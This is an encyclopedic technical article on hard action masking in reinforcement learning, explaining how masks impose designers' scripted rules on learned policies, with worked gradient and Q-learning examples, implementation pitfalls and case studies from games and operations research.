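# Hard action masking for imposing scripted rules on a learned policy

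## Learned policies, legal actions and the rules a designer may add

Hard action masking is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The program computes a score for every action it might take, and a hard mask sets some of those scores to negative infinity so that the program cannot pick those actions. Engineers mostly use masks to keep a game-playing program from attempting illegal moves. A mask can also block a legal move that the designer does not want, such as a high-risk bet. The subject here is this second use, which lets a designer impose a hand-written rule on otherwise learned behaviour.

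### How a policy learns to act

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a simulated warehouse. At each step the agent receives a state, a numerical description of the current situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to business planning. In its stock-ordering problem, the action is a quantity to order, the next state depends on uncertain demand and delivery times, and a sensible reward favours meeting demand while keeping storage costs down.

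A full run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's objective is the return, which is the sum of rewards from the present step onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An action that earns an immediate reward but ruins the position ten steps later can therefore have a poor return.

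A policy is a function that gives each available action a probability in each state. In current practice a neural network computes it. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per action, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_a}}{\sum_b e^{l_b}}$$

where $l_a$ is the logit of action $a$ in state $s$. The agent then draws an action at random according to these probabilities. Four actions with equal logits each get 0.25, and raising one logit enlarges that action's share at the expense of the rest. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so softmax leaves every action some probability, however low its logit. Training can make an action extremely rare, but with finite logits it cannot make the action impossible.

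Policy-gradient methods train the policy directly. The agent plays some episodes, and the algorithm then changes the network's parameters so that actions followed by a high return become more probable. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters so that expected return rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right]$$

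Here $J$ is the expected return and $\theta$ the parameters. Many versions also train a value function, which estimates the return from a given state, and subtract it from $G_t$. The update then depends on whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm of this kind that limits how far each update moves the policy.

In Q-learning, the network estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the return expected from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally takes a random one to explore. A mask can restrict both choices. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial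 Assembly Lines* (2025) sets the Q-values of infeasible actions to negative infinity before the agent picks the highest, and draws random exploratory actions only from the feasible ones.

### One list of outputs for every state

In most games the legal moves change from turn to turn, but as Stappert and colleagues note, a neural network must have the same number of output neurons in every state. The usual solution is to merge the moves of all states into one list and give the network an output for each. The drawback, as Huang and Ontañón (2020) explain in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, is that an action drawn from this list may be invalid in the current state. For example, the list includes buying an item even when the player doesn't have enough gold.

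Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) observe in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* that theorists typically assume the same actions in every state, although the classical theory can accommodate varying actions with heavier notation. Varying actions are harder to handle on graphics processors, which are fast because they apply one operation to a whole array of states and actions at once. Action lists of different lengths don't form a regular array, so practitioners adopted the boolean mask early on. The mask is an array of the same shape that marks each action as allowed or not.

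The proportion of entries on the merged list that are useless at a given moment depends on the game and can be very high. Huang and Ontañón ran their experiments in μRTS, a minimal strategy game on a grid, where the agent must first select a cell containing a unit that can act. Usually only two such units exist, so a random choice finds one 2 times in 16 on a 4 × 4 map and 2 times in 576 on a 24 × 24 map.

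### Masks in StarCraft II and Dota 2

Two commercial video games made the practice well known. In the strategy game StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (*StarCraft II*, 2017) released an interface that lets learning agents play it. They defined about 300 basic actions, most of which need further arguments such as a point on the screen, and put the total at roughly 10^8 possibilities. The Atari games that researchers had mostly used until then have about 10 basic actions (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaStar, a later agent that reached StarCraft II's top league, had about 10^26 possible choices at each step (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

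Only some of the 300 basic actions are available at any moment. For example, a player must select a unit before ordering a move. Human players see the available actions on a panel of the screen. The 2017 interface gives the agent an equivalent list at every step and treats any action outside it as an error. The 2017 agents used this list as a mask, removing the unavailable basic actions and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

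*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the world champions in April 2019 at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five heroes. Each of the agent's actions combines a primary action (attack, cast a spell, use an item) with a short delay, a target unit and a position offset. There are at most 30 primary actions, 4 delays, 189 units and 81 offsets, so the full action space has at most 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 entries. In the two games against the champions, an average of 8.1 primary actions were available at a time, and the average number of complete actions ranged from 8,000 to 80,000 depending on the hero. The team wrote simple filters for many of the primary actions, with checks such as whether a spell was still recharging or a valid target was nearby, and the policy could choose only from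 actions that passed.

Neither mask covered everything. The StarCraft II mask applied to the basic action but not to its arguments. OpenAI Five could still aim a spell at an invalid unit, and the game then did nothing. Such gaps are tolerable in a mask against illegal moves because the game itself rejects any illegal move the mask misses.

OpenAI Five also used hand-written scripts to buy items, choose which abilities to improve and control the courier that carries goods to the heroes. These scripts made whole decisions in place of the policy, whereas a mask removes some options and lets the policy choose among the rest. Berner and colleagues thought the agent could eventually have played better without the scripts, but kept them because it was already beating the best humans.

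### Impossible, pointless and unwanted actions

A designer may want to exclude an action because it is impossible, pointless, or unwanted despite being legal and perhaps profitable. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) similarly mentions masks that exclude actions that are "irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe".

The StarCraft II and Dota 2 masks remove impossible actions. A mask can also remove pointless actions, which the environment accepts but which have no effect. In *PUZZLES* (2024), a benchmark of logic puzzles, the mask removes moves that leave the puzzle unchanged, and agents then need fewer steps on average to reach a solution. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared two masks in small StarCraft II scenarios, one that removed only the unavailable actions and one that removed every action the task did not require.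 Masking the unavailable actions was crucial for learning in one scenario but brought no improvement in two others.

From here on, an invalid action is one that the environment does not permit or that has no effect. A forbidden action is one that is legal in the environment but that the designer's rule excludes. The environment would carry out a forbidden action like any other, and the agent may have learned that taking it increases its reward.

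Most published evidence on masking concerns impossible actions. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes logit masking as a common way to handle invalid actions, and *Two-Bridge* (2026), a StarCraft II benchmark, uses a mask so that the agent can attack only when enemies are present. Masking has also been applied to possible actions. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews several systems that mask moves a vehicle could make, so Stappert and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, masking had until then been used only for impossible actions. One of the reviewed systems filters out lane changes that could end in a collision and hands over to an adaptive cruise control when no safe action remains. It avoided all collisions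 on a dataset of recorded motorway traffic. The review still classes such systems as "invalid-action masking", and this loose use of "invalid" may be one reason why work on masking legal actions is hard to find.

Stappert and colleagues study the masking of legal actions. In their inventory example, a rule of thumb limits each order to twice the previous period's demand. A larger order is possible, but much of the stock would probably sit unsold. They expect such a rule to help the agent earn more, or at least avoid some obvious mistakes. The driving masks are similar, since a crash is bad under almost any reward a designer would write. A rule against an action that increases the agent's own reward on average is a harder case, and there is even less evidence on it.

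It would be a mistake to carry results on invalid actions straight over to forbidden ones. No good strategy depends on a move that cannot happen, so a correct mask on invalid actions leaves the best attainable return where it was and only shortens the search for it. A mask on forbidden actions removes real options. If one of them was the best move in some state, the best attainable return may fall, and it can never rise. (What an agent actually achieves may still improve, because a smaller choice is easier to learn.)

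Gaps in the mask also matter more when it imposes a designer's rule than when it filters out invalid actions. An invalid action that gets through usually wastes a step or produces an error message, but a legal action that the designer has forbidden will be carried out, because nothing in the environment enforces the rule.

The StarCraft II interface supplies a list of available actions, but an environment cannot supply the rule a designer wants to add, so someone has to write it. Hand-written masks can be wrong even about which actions are legal. In *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games*, Kristensen and Burelli (2020) had to define their own mask because the game simulator did not provide one. Their definition of a valid move was correct for the 11 levels they tested but, as they acknowledge, wrong for later levels.

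### Hard masks, soft masks and penalties

Masking is one of several ways to steer an agent away from an action.

- A hard mask is a yes-or-no list over actions that gives every excluded action probability zero.
- A soft mask is information or a bias that discourages an action without excluding it.
- A penalty is a negative reward that the agent receives when it takes an unwanted action.

Usage varies, mostly over the word "soft". Kristensen and Burelli's soft mask is an extra layer in the agent's input that marks the valid moves, which the agent can ignore. In *CALM* (2026), a method for cutting short needless deliberation in language models, soft masking progressively lowers the scores of certain words, while hard masking bans them. In *VAM* (2026), a study of chess-playing language models, a finite penalty makes the mask a soft constraint. As the penalty grows without limit, the optimal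 policy gives the excluded actions probability zero, as a hard mask would. This equivalence applies to the optimal policy but not to the learning process, because an agent that learns from penalties alone has to take an excluded action, probably many times, before it learns to avoid it.

### A running example

Consider an agent in a strategy game with four actions: hold, trade, advance and gamble. The game permits all four in every state. In one particular state the player's reserves are low, and the policy network produces these logits:

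| Action | Logit |
|---|---|
| hold | 1.0 |
| trade | 0.5 |
| advance | 0.0 |
| gamble | 2.0 |

The gamble action has the highest score because gambling earned a high reward on average during training, even though it sometimes ruins a player with low reserves. The agent has learned correctly given the reward as written. But the designer does not want such a player to risk ruin, and so adds a rule that forbids gambling when reserves are low.

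This is a scripted rule, a hand-written condition on the state or history that determines which actions are forbidden. In the state above, it forbids gamble and leaves hold, trade and advance as the allowed set, the actions that remain once the mask is applied. In a state with ample reserves, the rule forbids nothing and the allowed set contains all four actions. A program can't apply the rule until "low" is defined by a number.

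## Applying the mask to the logits, step by step

A hard mask acts between the network's last layer and the draw of an action. Write $m(s,a)$ for the mask, which is 1 if action $a$ is in the allowed set in state $s$ and 0 if the rule forbids it. The masked policy is

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\, e^{l_a}}{\sum_b m(s,b)\, e^{l_b}}$$

Programs usually reach the same result by replacing each forbidden logit with negative infinity and then applying softmax as before, because $e^{-\infty}$ is zero.

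### The procedure

1. The network computes a logit for every action, including the forbidden ones.
2. The program evaluates the rule in the current state, which gives the mask.
3. It replaces each forbidden logit with negative infinity.
4. Softmax turns the resulting logits into probabilities.
5. The program draws an action from these probabilities and sends it to the environment.
6. It stores the state, the action, the reward, the action's log-probability under the masked policy, and the mask itself.
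7. At the update, the algorithm runs the network on the stored state again, applies the stored mask to the new logits, and computes the gradient from the resulting probabilities.

The first two steps can come in either order. SB3-Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.ppo_mask.ppo_mask*, a public implementation of PPO with masks, gets the mask from the environment first and then passes it to the policy along with the state.

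The program has to store the mask because it updates the policy only after collecting a whole batch of steps. By default, the SB3-Contrib code collects 2,048 steps from each copy of the environment and then goes through the batch ten times. By then the environment is in a different state, so the program can no longer use it to look up which actions the rule forbade at an earlier step. On each pass, PPO divides the new probability of the stored action by the old one and uses this ratio to limit the size of the update. Before the first change to the parameters, the two probabilities must be equal, so the ratio should be one (as in the code's own comment), and a programmer can check this to test whether the masks match. If an action had probability 0.506 with the mask and the update recomputes it as 0.213 without the mask (the error known as naive masking), the ratio starts at 0.42, far outside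 the default limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

The same care is needed when separate programs do the acting and the learning. Bamford and Ovalle (2021) train agents this way in *Generalising Discrete Action Spaces with Conditional Action Trees*, so the policy that chose an action is usually slightly older than the one being updated. Their correction for this difference also uses a ratio of probabilities, and they point out that both policies must apply the same masks.

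The value function needs no mask because it outputs a single number per state. It learns from returns the agent earned under the mask, so it estimates the value of a state for an agent that must obey the rule.

### The running example

In the strategy game from the previous section, the logits were 1.0 for hold, 0.5 for trade, 0.0 for advance and 2.0 for gamble. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1.649, 1.000 and 7.389, which sum to 12.756. Without gamble the sum is 5.367, so the probability of hold rises from 2.718/12.756 = 0.213 to 2.718/5.367 = 0.506. The last two columns below give the gradient of the log-probability of hold with respect to the four logits when the agent draws hold.

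| Action | Raw probability | Masked probability | Gradient, unmasked | Gradient, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold | 0.213 | 0.506 | 0.787 | 0.494 |
| trade | 0.129 | 0.307 | −0.129 | −0.307 |
| advance | 0.078 | 0.186 | −0.078 | −0.186 |
| gamble | 0.579 | 0 | −0.579 | 0 |

The mask doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the allowed actions, so hold is 1.65 times as likely as trade both before and after. *No Prior Mask* (2023) gives an equivalent method that works on the probabilities instead of the logits. It sets the excluded probabilities to zero and divides the rest by one minus the total removed. For hold, this is 0.213/(1 − 0.579), which is again 0.506. An agent that always takes the most probable action would gamble under the raw policy and hold under the masked one.

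### What happens to the gradient

For an allowed action $a$, the logarithm of the masked probability is

$$\log \pi'(a \mid s) = l_a - \log \sum_{b\ \text{allowed}} e^{l_b}$$

No forbidden logit appears on the right-hand side, so the derivative with respect to a forbidden logit is zero. For the action the agent drew, the derivative is one minus its masked probability. For any other allowed action, it is the negative of that action's masked probability. These rules give the last column of the table.

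The entries of such a gradient sum to zero, apart from rounding, so sign errors are easy to spot. *Optimizing Navigation And Chemical Application in Precision Agriculture With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a masked gradient of (0.75, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for a five-action example, but the last three entries should be negative.

Suppose drawing hold led to a return of 1, the step size is 0.1, and the four logits are themselves the parameters. After the masked update, the logits are 1.049, 0.469, −0.019 and 2.0. Gamble's logit is unchanged, and its raw probability falls only from 0.579 to 0.576. The unmasked update would have lowered it to 0.556. The mask prevents the agent from gambling in this state, but if the mask were removed, the agent would gamble almost as often as before the update.

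*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* points out that training lowers the logit of an allowed action that turns out worse than expected, but a masked action's logit receives no gradient. A high raw score on a forbidden action may therefore be left over from the network's initial values.

In a real network, a forbidden action's logit does not stay fixed, because all states share the same parameters. If gambling earns high reward when reserves are ample, training will raise gamble's logit there, and some of the increase will probably carry over to states with low reserves. This does not affect the policy's action probabilities in those states while the mask is in place.

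Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, study how such carry-over affects invalid actions. In their example, an agent must walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. Without a mask, the agent tries to descend in the corridor, fails, and learns to avoid the action. Because the parameters are shared, it also becomes less likely to descend at the staircase, which it has not yet reached. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of descending at the staircase falls exponentially as this pressure accumulates. A mask removes the pressure by setting the invalid action's gradient to zero.

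Because of the same zero, the network gets no training signal for telling the corridor from the staircase. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's internal features in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was not. The correlation was near 0.8 with masking alone and about 0.4 when they also trained the network to predict validity.

Only part of this applies to a designer's rule. The proof of suppression assumes that an invalid action is always worse than some valid one, which is reasonable for walking into a wall but false for a forbidden gamble that gives a good return on average. Unmasked training would raise the probability of such a gamble. The finding about internal features depends only on the missing gradient, so it should hold for forbidden actions as well.

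### Why the masked update is valid

It isn't obvious that the policy-gradient formula still works once outside code has interfered with the probabilities. Huang and Ontañón proved that it does. The masked update is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi'_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right]$$

and their proposition is that this is the true policy gradient of the masked policy.

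In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, with derivatives 1 and 0 respectively. The logits are differentiable in the network's parameters, and softmax is differentiable in the logits, so the masked probabilities are also differentiable in the parameters. The policy gradient theorem requires only this differentiability, so it applies to the masked policy. The mask amounts to one more fixed layer at the end of the network.

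The proof holds for any mask that depends on the state and not on the policy's parameters, including one that forbids legal and profitable moves. Stappert and colleagues use the same gradient for their masks on legal actions. Their formula takes the expectation over the raw policy, but the theorem applies only if the episodes are sampled from the masked policy.

The proof does not cover a rule that depends on the policy's own parameters. For example, the designer might forbid gambling whenever the value function's estimate falls below some threshold. If the value function shares parameters with the policy, a small change in those parameters can switch the mask on or off, which makes the masked probabilities jump.

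Huang and Ontañón proved only that each update points, on average, in the right direction for the masked policy. They did not prove that a long series of such updates arrives at a good policy, although Reboul and colleagues cite the result as showing that masking preserves the convergence of policy-gradient methods. Zabounidis and colleagues note that existing convergence analyses of softmax policies assume that every action is admissible. The proof also doesn't show that the rule is a good one or that the raw policy improves, and the raw policy may get worse while the masked policy gets better.

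### Negative infinity or a large negative number

Many implementations use a large negative number instead of negative infinity. Huang and Ontañón suggest −10^8, and the SB3-Contrib masking function that rllyryan (2023) quotes in *What modifications do I need to mask the inputs* uses the same constant. Mathematically, this leaves the forbidden action a tiny positive probability, which Grams (2023) calls "virtually zero" in *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning*. In practice it is exactly zero, because in single precision (the usual 32-bit number format) $e^x$ rounds to zero once $x$ falls below about −104.

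The choice of constant matters more in half precision, a 16-bit format whose largest finite number is 65,504. Because −10^8 does not fit, the program either stops with an overflow error or converts the constant to negative infinity without warning, depending on the operation. Negative infinity then causes the problems described below. A constant such as −10^4 fits and is still far below any ordinary logit.

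Negative infinity causes trouble in the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Many policy-gradient algorithms reward the agent for keeping it high, so that exploration continues. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s) \log \pi'(a \mid s)$$

and for a forbidden action the term is zero times negative infinity. Computer arithmetic has no answer to this product and returns "not a number" (NaN), which spreads through the update to all the parameters. With −10^8, the product is zero times a finite number, and the problem disappears.

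Unity's *Fix issue where NaNs are outputted by the policy when training Match3* repairs this kind of failure in a masked policy for a tile-matching game by adding a small constant inside the logarithm. PyTorch's *MaskedCategorical*, which uses negative infinity by default, instead sums the entropy over only the allowed actions. In the running example, this gives 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three actions. With either method, the entropy should come from the masked policy, because an entropy bonus on the raw policy would also change gamble's logit, even though the agent cannot gamble.

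Rounding can cause a further error when there are many actions. PyTorch checks that a set of probabilities sums to one, and in single precision the sum can differ from one by more than the tolerance. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* (2026), SB3-Contrib's masking function could crash for this reason until a fix in April 2026.

### When the mask leaves nothing

The two methods differ most when the rule forbids every action. With negative infinity, every exponential is zero, softmax divides zero by zero, and the draw normally fails with an error. With −10^8 in place of each logit, all the logits are equal, so softmax gives each of the four actions in the running example a probability of 0.25. The program would then choose at random among forbidden actions without any warning.

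Some implementations add the large negative number to the forbidden logits instead of replacing them (Grams; Bamford and Ovalle). This makes no difference while at least one action is allowed. If every action is forbidden, however, the same number is added to every logit, which preserves the differences between them, and softmax depends only on those differences. With a constant of −10^4, the result is very close to the raw policy, and the agent gambles with probability 0.58. With −10^8 in single precision, the result is uniform, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart and rounding removes the differences.

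An empty allowed set is easy to produce by accident. The masking *Tutorial* for PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments, has a guard and a prisoner on a 7 × 7 grid. The game allows the guard to step onto the escape cell, but the tutorial's mask is meant to prevent this, so the restriction is a designer's rule. The code checks the horizontal and vertical coordinates separately, so it blocks a move left if the escape cell is anywhere in the next column to the left, and a move up if it is anywhere in the next row up.

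When the guard is in the bottom right corner, at (6, 6), and the escape cell is at (5, 5), all four moves are masked. The grid edges block right and down, and the rule blocks left and up, even though the guard could not reach the diagonal escape cell in one move. The guard starts in this corner with a hand-written mask that allows left and up, so the error appears only if it leaves and comes back. The escape cell is at (5, 5) in one game out of 16. A short test could easily miss this case, and a program that uses −10^8 would not report it.

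The environment does not block forbidden actions, so the program should check that at least one permitted action remains before it applies softmax. The designer should decide in advance what happens if none remains, for instance by choosing a fallback action.

### Masked Q-learning

Q-learning has no softmax and no logits, but the same mask applies. Besides the exploratory draw and the greedy choice, it has to restrict a third step, the update target, which should take its maximum only over the allowed set of the next state. With $A(s')$ for the allowed set in the next state, the target is

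$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q(s', a')$$

Both Grams and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapt deep Q-learning in this way.

Of the three places to apply the mask, the target is the easiest to forget, because the agent obeys the rule even when the target is unmasked. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state with low reserves, where the Q-values are 3 for hold, 2 for trade, 1 for advance and 5 for gamble. With a discount factor of 0.9, the masked target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The unmasked target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which includes the value of a gamble the rule forbids, so the agent will overvalue actions that lead to such states. Experience won't correct this error, because the agent never gambles with low reserves, so gamble's Q-value there never receives a direct update.

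The program needs the mask of the next state to compute this target. An algorithm that learns from stored experience should therefore save two masks with each step, one for the state in which the agent acted and one for the state it reached. (With a rule that depends only on the stored state, it can recompute them instead.)

Gymnasium's *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment* gives a complete example in which a taxi on a grid picks up a passenger and drops them off. The code applies the mask in all three places, but anyone adapting it should change two details. If no action is allowed, the exploratory branch stops with an error, while the greedy branch draws from all six actions without warning. The code also skips the update on the last step of an episode, so the reward for delivering the passenger never affects the Q-values.

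The theory is stronger here than for policy gradients in one respect, because convergence has been proved for the tabular case, in which the program keeps a separate number for every state and action. *β-DQN* (2025) uses a mask to exclude actions that the agent has rarely tried, and proves that the masked update converges to the best values attainable with the remaining actions. *RECREG* (2026) proves a similar result for safety restrictions. It shows that each masked update reduces the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most the discount factor times the previous distance. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single set of values, which are optimal under the restriction. Neither proof extends to a neural network, where changing one estimate also changes others.

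The *RECREG* proof assumes that rewards are never negative, and its update assigns forbidden actions a value of zero. This is harmless under that assumption because no allowed action can be worth less. In a game where most steps give a negative reward, zero could be the highest value in the table, and a program that used it without restricting the maximum to allowed actions would then make the forbidden actions look best. Reboul and colleagues object more generally to expressing a mask by zeroing rewards when an agent has to learn, because this mixes certain knowledge of what is permitted with a noisy reward signal.

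### Actions made of several parts

When an action has several parts, as in StarCraft II and Dota 2, the network can produce a separate set of logits for each part. If the program draws the parts independently, the probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

This design keeps the number of logits small. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, trained agents to play the full game of μRTS, the minimal strategy game mentioned earlier. By their count, one unit's action takes 301 logits when its parts are separate, but would take about 50 million if every combination had its own logit.

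Separate masks can't express every rule. Suppose the agent in the running example also chooses a small or large stake, and the designer wants to forbid only large gambles. Of the 4 × 2 = 8 combinations, 7 should remain. Masking gamble in the first part also removes small gambles, and masking the large stake in the second part also removes large trades. Two separate masks always allow every combination of an allowed first part with an allowed second part, so they can't leave exactly the 7 combinations required here.

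Bamford and Ovalle describe the same problem in game interfaces that list the available choices for each part of an action. An order may be possible for only some units, so a mask built from these lists can still allow an order that the selected unit cannot carry out.

One solution is to merge the parts into a single list of combinations. PyTorch's *ActionMask* describes an interface that does this automatically when the environment supplies a mask over combinations. For a board with 5 rows and 5 columns, it turns the choice of a row and a column into one choice among 25 cells, so the mask can exclude any cell separately. This method is simple and exact, but the list grows as the product of the sizes of the parts.

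The alternative is to draw the parts in sequence and choose each mask based on the parts already drawn. In the example, the program first draws the type of action. If it draws gamble, it masks the large stake, and otherwise it allows both stakes. Bamford and Ovalle generalise this into a conditional action tree. Each branch of the tree is a choice for one part, and each node holds the mask for the next part. In their experiments on a puzzle game about pushing coloured boxes together, agents with this structure matched the performance of agents with ordinary action spaces, with far fewer logits.

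These two solutions forbid the same combinations but give different probabilities. Suppose the network gives each stake a probability of 0.5. Before masking, small and large gambles each have probability 0.290. Drawing in sequence keeps the probability of gambling at 0.579 but makes every gamble small. Masking the merged list removes the 0.290 for large gambles and spreads it over the seven remaining combinations in proportion to their probabilities, which lowers the probability of gambling to 0.408. A designer who wants the rule to make gambling less frequent, and not just lower the stakes, might prefer the merged list.

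When the program draws an action in parts, it must also mask any choice that would leave no allowed option for a later part. For example, if the rule forbids both stakes for a gamble, the program must mask gamble at the first draw. At the update, the log-probability of the whole action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, each under the mask that applied when the program drew it, so the program must store the mask for every part.

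Huang and colleagues compared partial and complete masks. In one version of their agent, the program first samples a unit, then gets the game's mask for that unit's orders and their details, such as direction. Masking only the type of order had little effect on the agent's play, but masking the details too improved it considerably. They suggest that incomplete masks may explain why masking had made less difference in StarCraft II.

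### How libraries pass the mask

Libraries differ in how they pass the mask from the environment to the policy. In all the libraries below, 1 or "true" marks an allowed action.

| Documentation | Where the mask travels |
|---|---|
| SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO* | A method of the environment called `action_masks`, or a wrapper that calls a function written by the user |
| PyTorch | An entry called `action_mask` in the data that the environment returns after each step |
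| Gymnasium (Taxi) | An entry called `action_mask` in the extra information returned with each state |
| PettingZoo | An entry called `action_mask` inside each agent's observation |

SB3-Contrib collects the mask automatically during training but not afterwards. To use the trained policy, the programmer must fetch the mask at every step and pass it to the prediction function, and the documentation warns that this is "manual and optional outside of learning". If the programmer forgets to pass the mask, the masking code that rllyryan quotes restores the original logits, and the policy runs unmasked without any error message. When the mask enforces a designer's rule, it is safer to wrap the prediction function in code that won't return an action without a mask.

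According to the same documentation, the method supports discrete actions, including those with several parts, but not continuous actions or policies with memory. Evaluation requires special versions of the usual functions because the standard ones ignore the mask. A standard tool for checking a new environment also ignores the mask and sends random actions, so a forbidden action in its output does not mean the mask has failed.

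## Turning a scripted rule into a mask

A scripted rule becomes a mask once a program can evaluate it for every action in every state. In the running example, this means replacing "low reserves" with a number. With a threshold of 20, a single line of code can set the mask entry for gamble to 0 when reserves are below 20 and leave every entry at 1 otherwise. The rule then treats nearly identical positions differently, since a player can gamble with reserves of 20 but not 19.

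A mask on legal actions can forbid a high-risk move like this one. Designers have also used masks to remove senseless moves, keep an agent close to a rule of thumb, and force one action by masking all the others.

### Senseless moves in a football game

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity is Strength*, trained agents for Google Research Football, a simulated football game in which each player has 19 actions, such as running in one of eight directions, passing, shooting and sliding. They wrote a mask with five rules:

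- A player far from the ball cannot pass or shoot.
- A player far from the ball cannot slide unless an opponent has the ball.
- A player who is not sprinting or dribbling cannot stop sprinting or dribbling.
- A player who is already sprinting or dribbling cannot start again.
- A player cannot shoot from their own half.

The rules on sprinting and dribbling only remove actions that would have no effect. The last rule removes shots from the player's own half, which the game would carry out like any other shot. Sun and colleagues considered these shots meaningless. They also thought that hand-written rules could limit the variety of the agent's strategies, so they tried to restrict as few actions as possible.

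Even this small mask seems to have done some harm. The agent that won both tracks of a 2022 competition had no mask. In a separate test, the team took an agent that had trained for a month without a mask and trained it for another 48 hours with one. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on results against other agents, ended slightly below that of an agent that kept training without the mask. One reason they give is that a shot from the back of the field also clears the ball away from the player's own goal, whereas the rule was written as if shots were only for scoring.

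This is weak evidence about any single rule. The drop was small, the test added all five rules at once, and, as Sun and colleagues note, an agent that learned to play without a mask may not be suited to training with one.

### Staying close to a rule of thumb

Stappert and colleagues tested masks that encode human expertise in three business problems. Their starting point is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that recommends an action $h(s)$ in each state. If the actions have a natural order, as order quantities do, a mask can allow only those within a distance $M$ of the recommendation:

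$$m(s,a) = 1 \text{ if } |a - h(s)| \le M, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With $M = 0$, the agent can only copy the heuristic. A larger $M$ lets it improve on the recommendation. A one-sided version allows every action at or above the recommendation, or every action at or below it.

They tried both versions on a stock-ordering problem. In each period, the agent orders a multiple of 10 units, from 0 to 100, while demand averages 5. Orders arrive after four periods in one setup and after a random delay of one to eight periods in the other. Keeping a unit in stock costs 1 per period, and each lost sale costs either 1 or 4. The heuristic is to order enough to bring current stock plus outstanding orders up to a target of 18 when a lost sale costs 1, or 25 when it costs 4.

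Suppose the target is 25 and the company has 8 units in stock and 10 on order, so the heuristic recommends ordering 7 more. A band of 10 on either side runs from −3 to 17, so the agent can order 0 or 10. The one-sided mask requires at least 7, so the agent can order 10 or more. The table gives the average cost per period after training.

| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Band | One-sided mask |
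|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The band lowers costs by about 5% when a lost sale costs 4, but both masks raise costs, by up to 16%, when it costs 1. The heuristic is known to approach the optimal policy as lost sales become more expensive, so it is a worse guide when they are cheap. Stappert and colleagues conclude that an overly strict mask based on an imperfect heuristic can stop the agent from learning a better policy. Their band is strict, allowing at most three of the eleven quantities, and they did not try a wider one. They also appear to have trained only one policy for each setting, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

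In the second problem, stricter masks worked better. A company can switch off its air conditioning at most three times a day and must keep its electricity load below 1.24 in each of 96 periods of 15 minutes. The agent receives its only reward at the end of the day, 1 for success or −1 for failure. The mask forbids switching off the air conditioning unless the forecast load reaches a threshold. The table gives the percentage of 100 test days on which the trained agent succeeded, at three levels of forecast error, measured by its standard deviation.

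| Forecast error | No mask, or threshold up to 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 23 | 31 | 61 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 34 |

This is probably because an untrained agent switches off about half the time, so it uses up its three chances within about the first hour and a half. It then has none left for the later peaks and almost never experiences a successful day to learn from. The mask saves those chances for periods when they might matter. Nearly all the actions it forbade here were bad, whereas in the stock problem where lost sales cost little, the forbidden actions included some of the best.

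### Forcing an action

A mask that leaves only one action forces the agent to take it. The masked probability of that action is 1 whatever the logits are, so the policy gradient for that step is zero. The value function can still learn from the reward.

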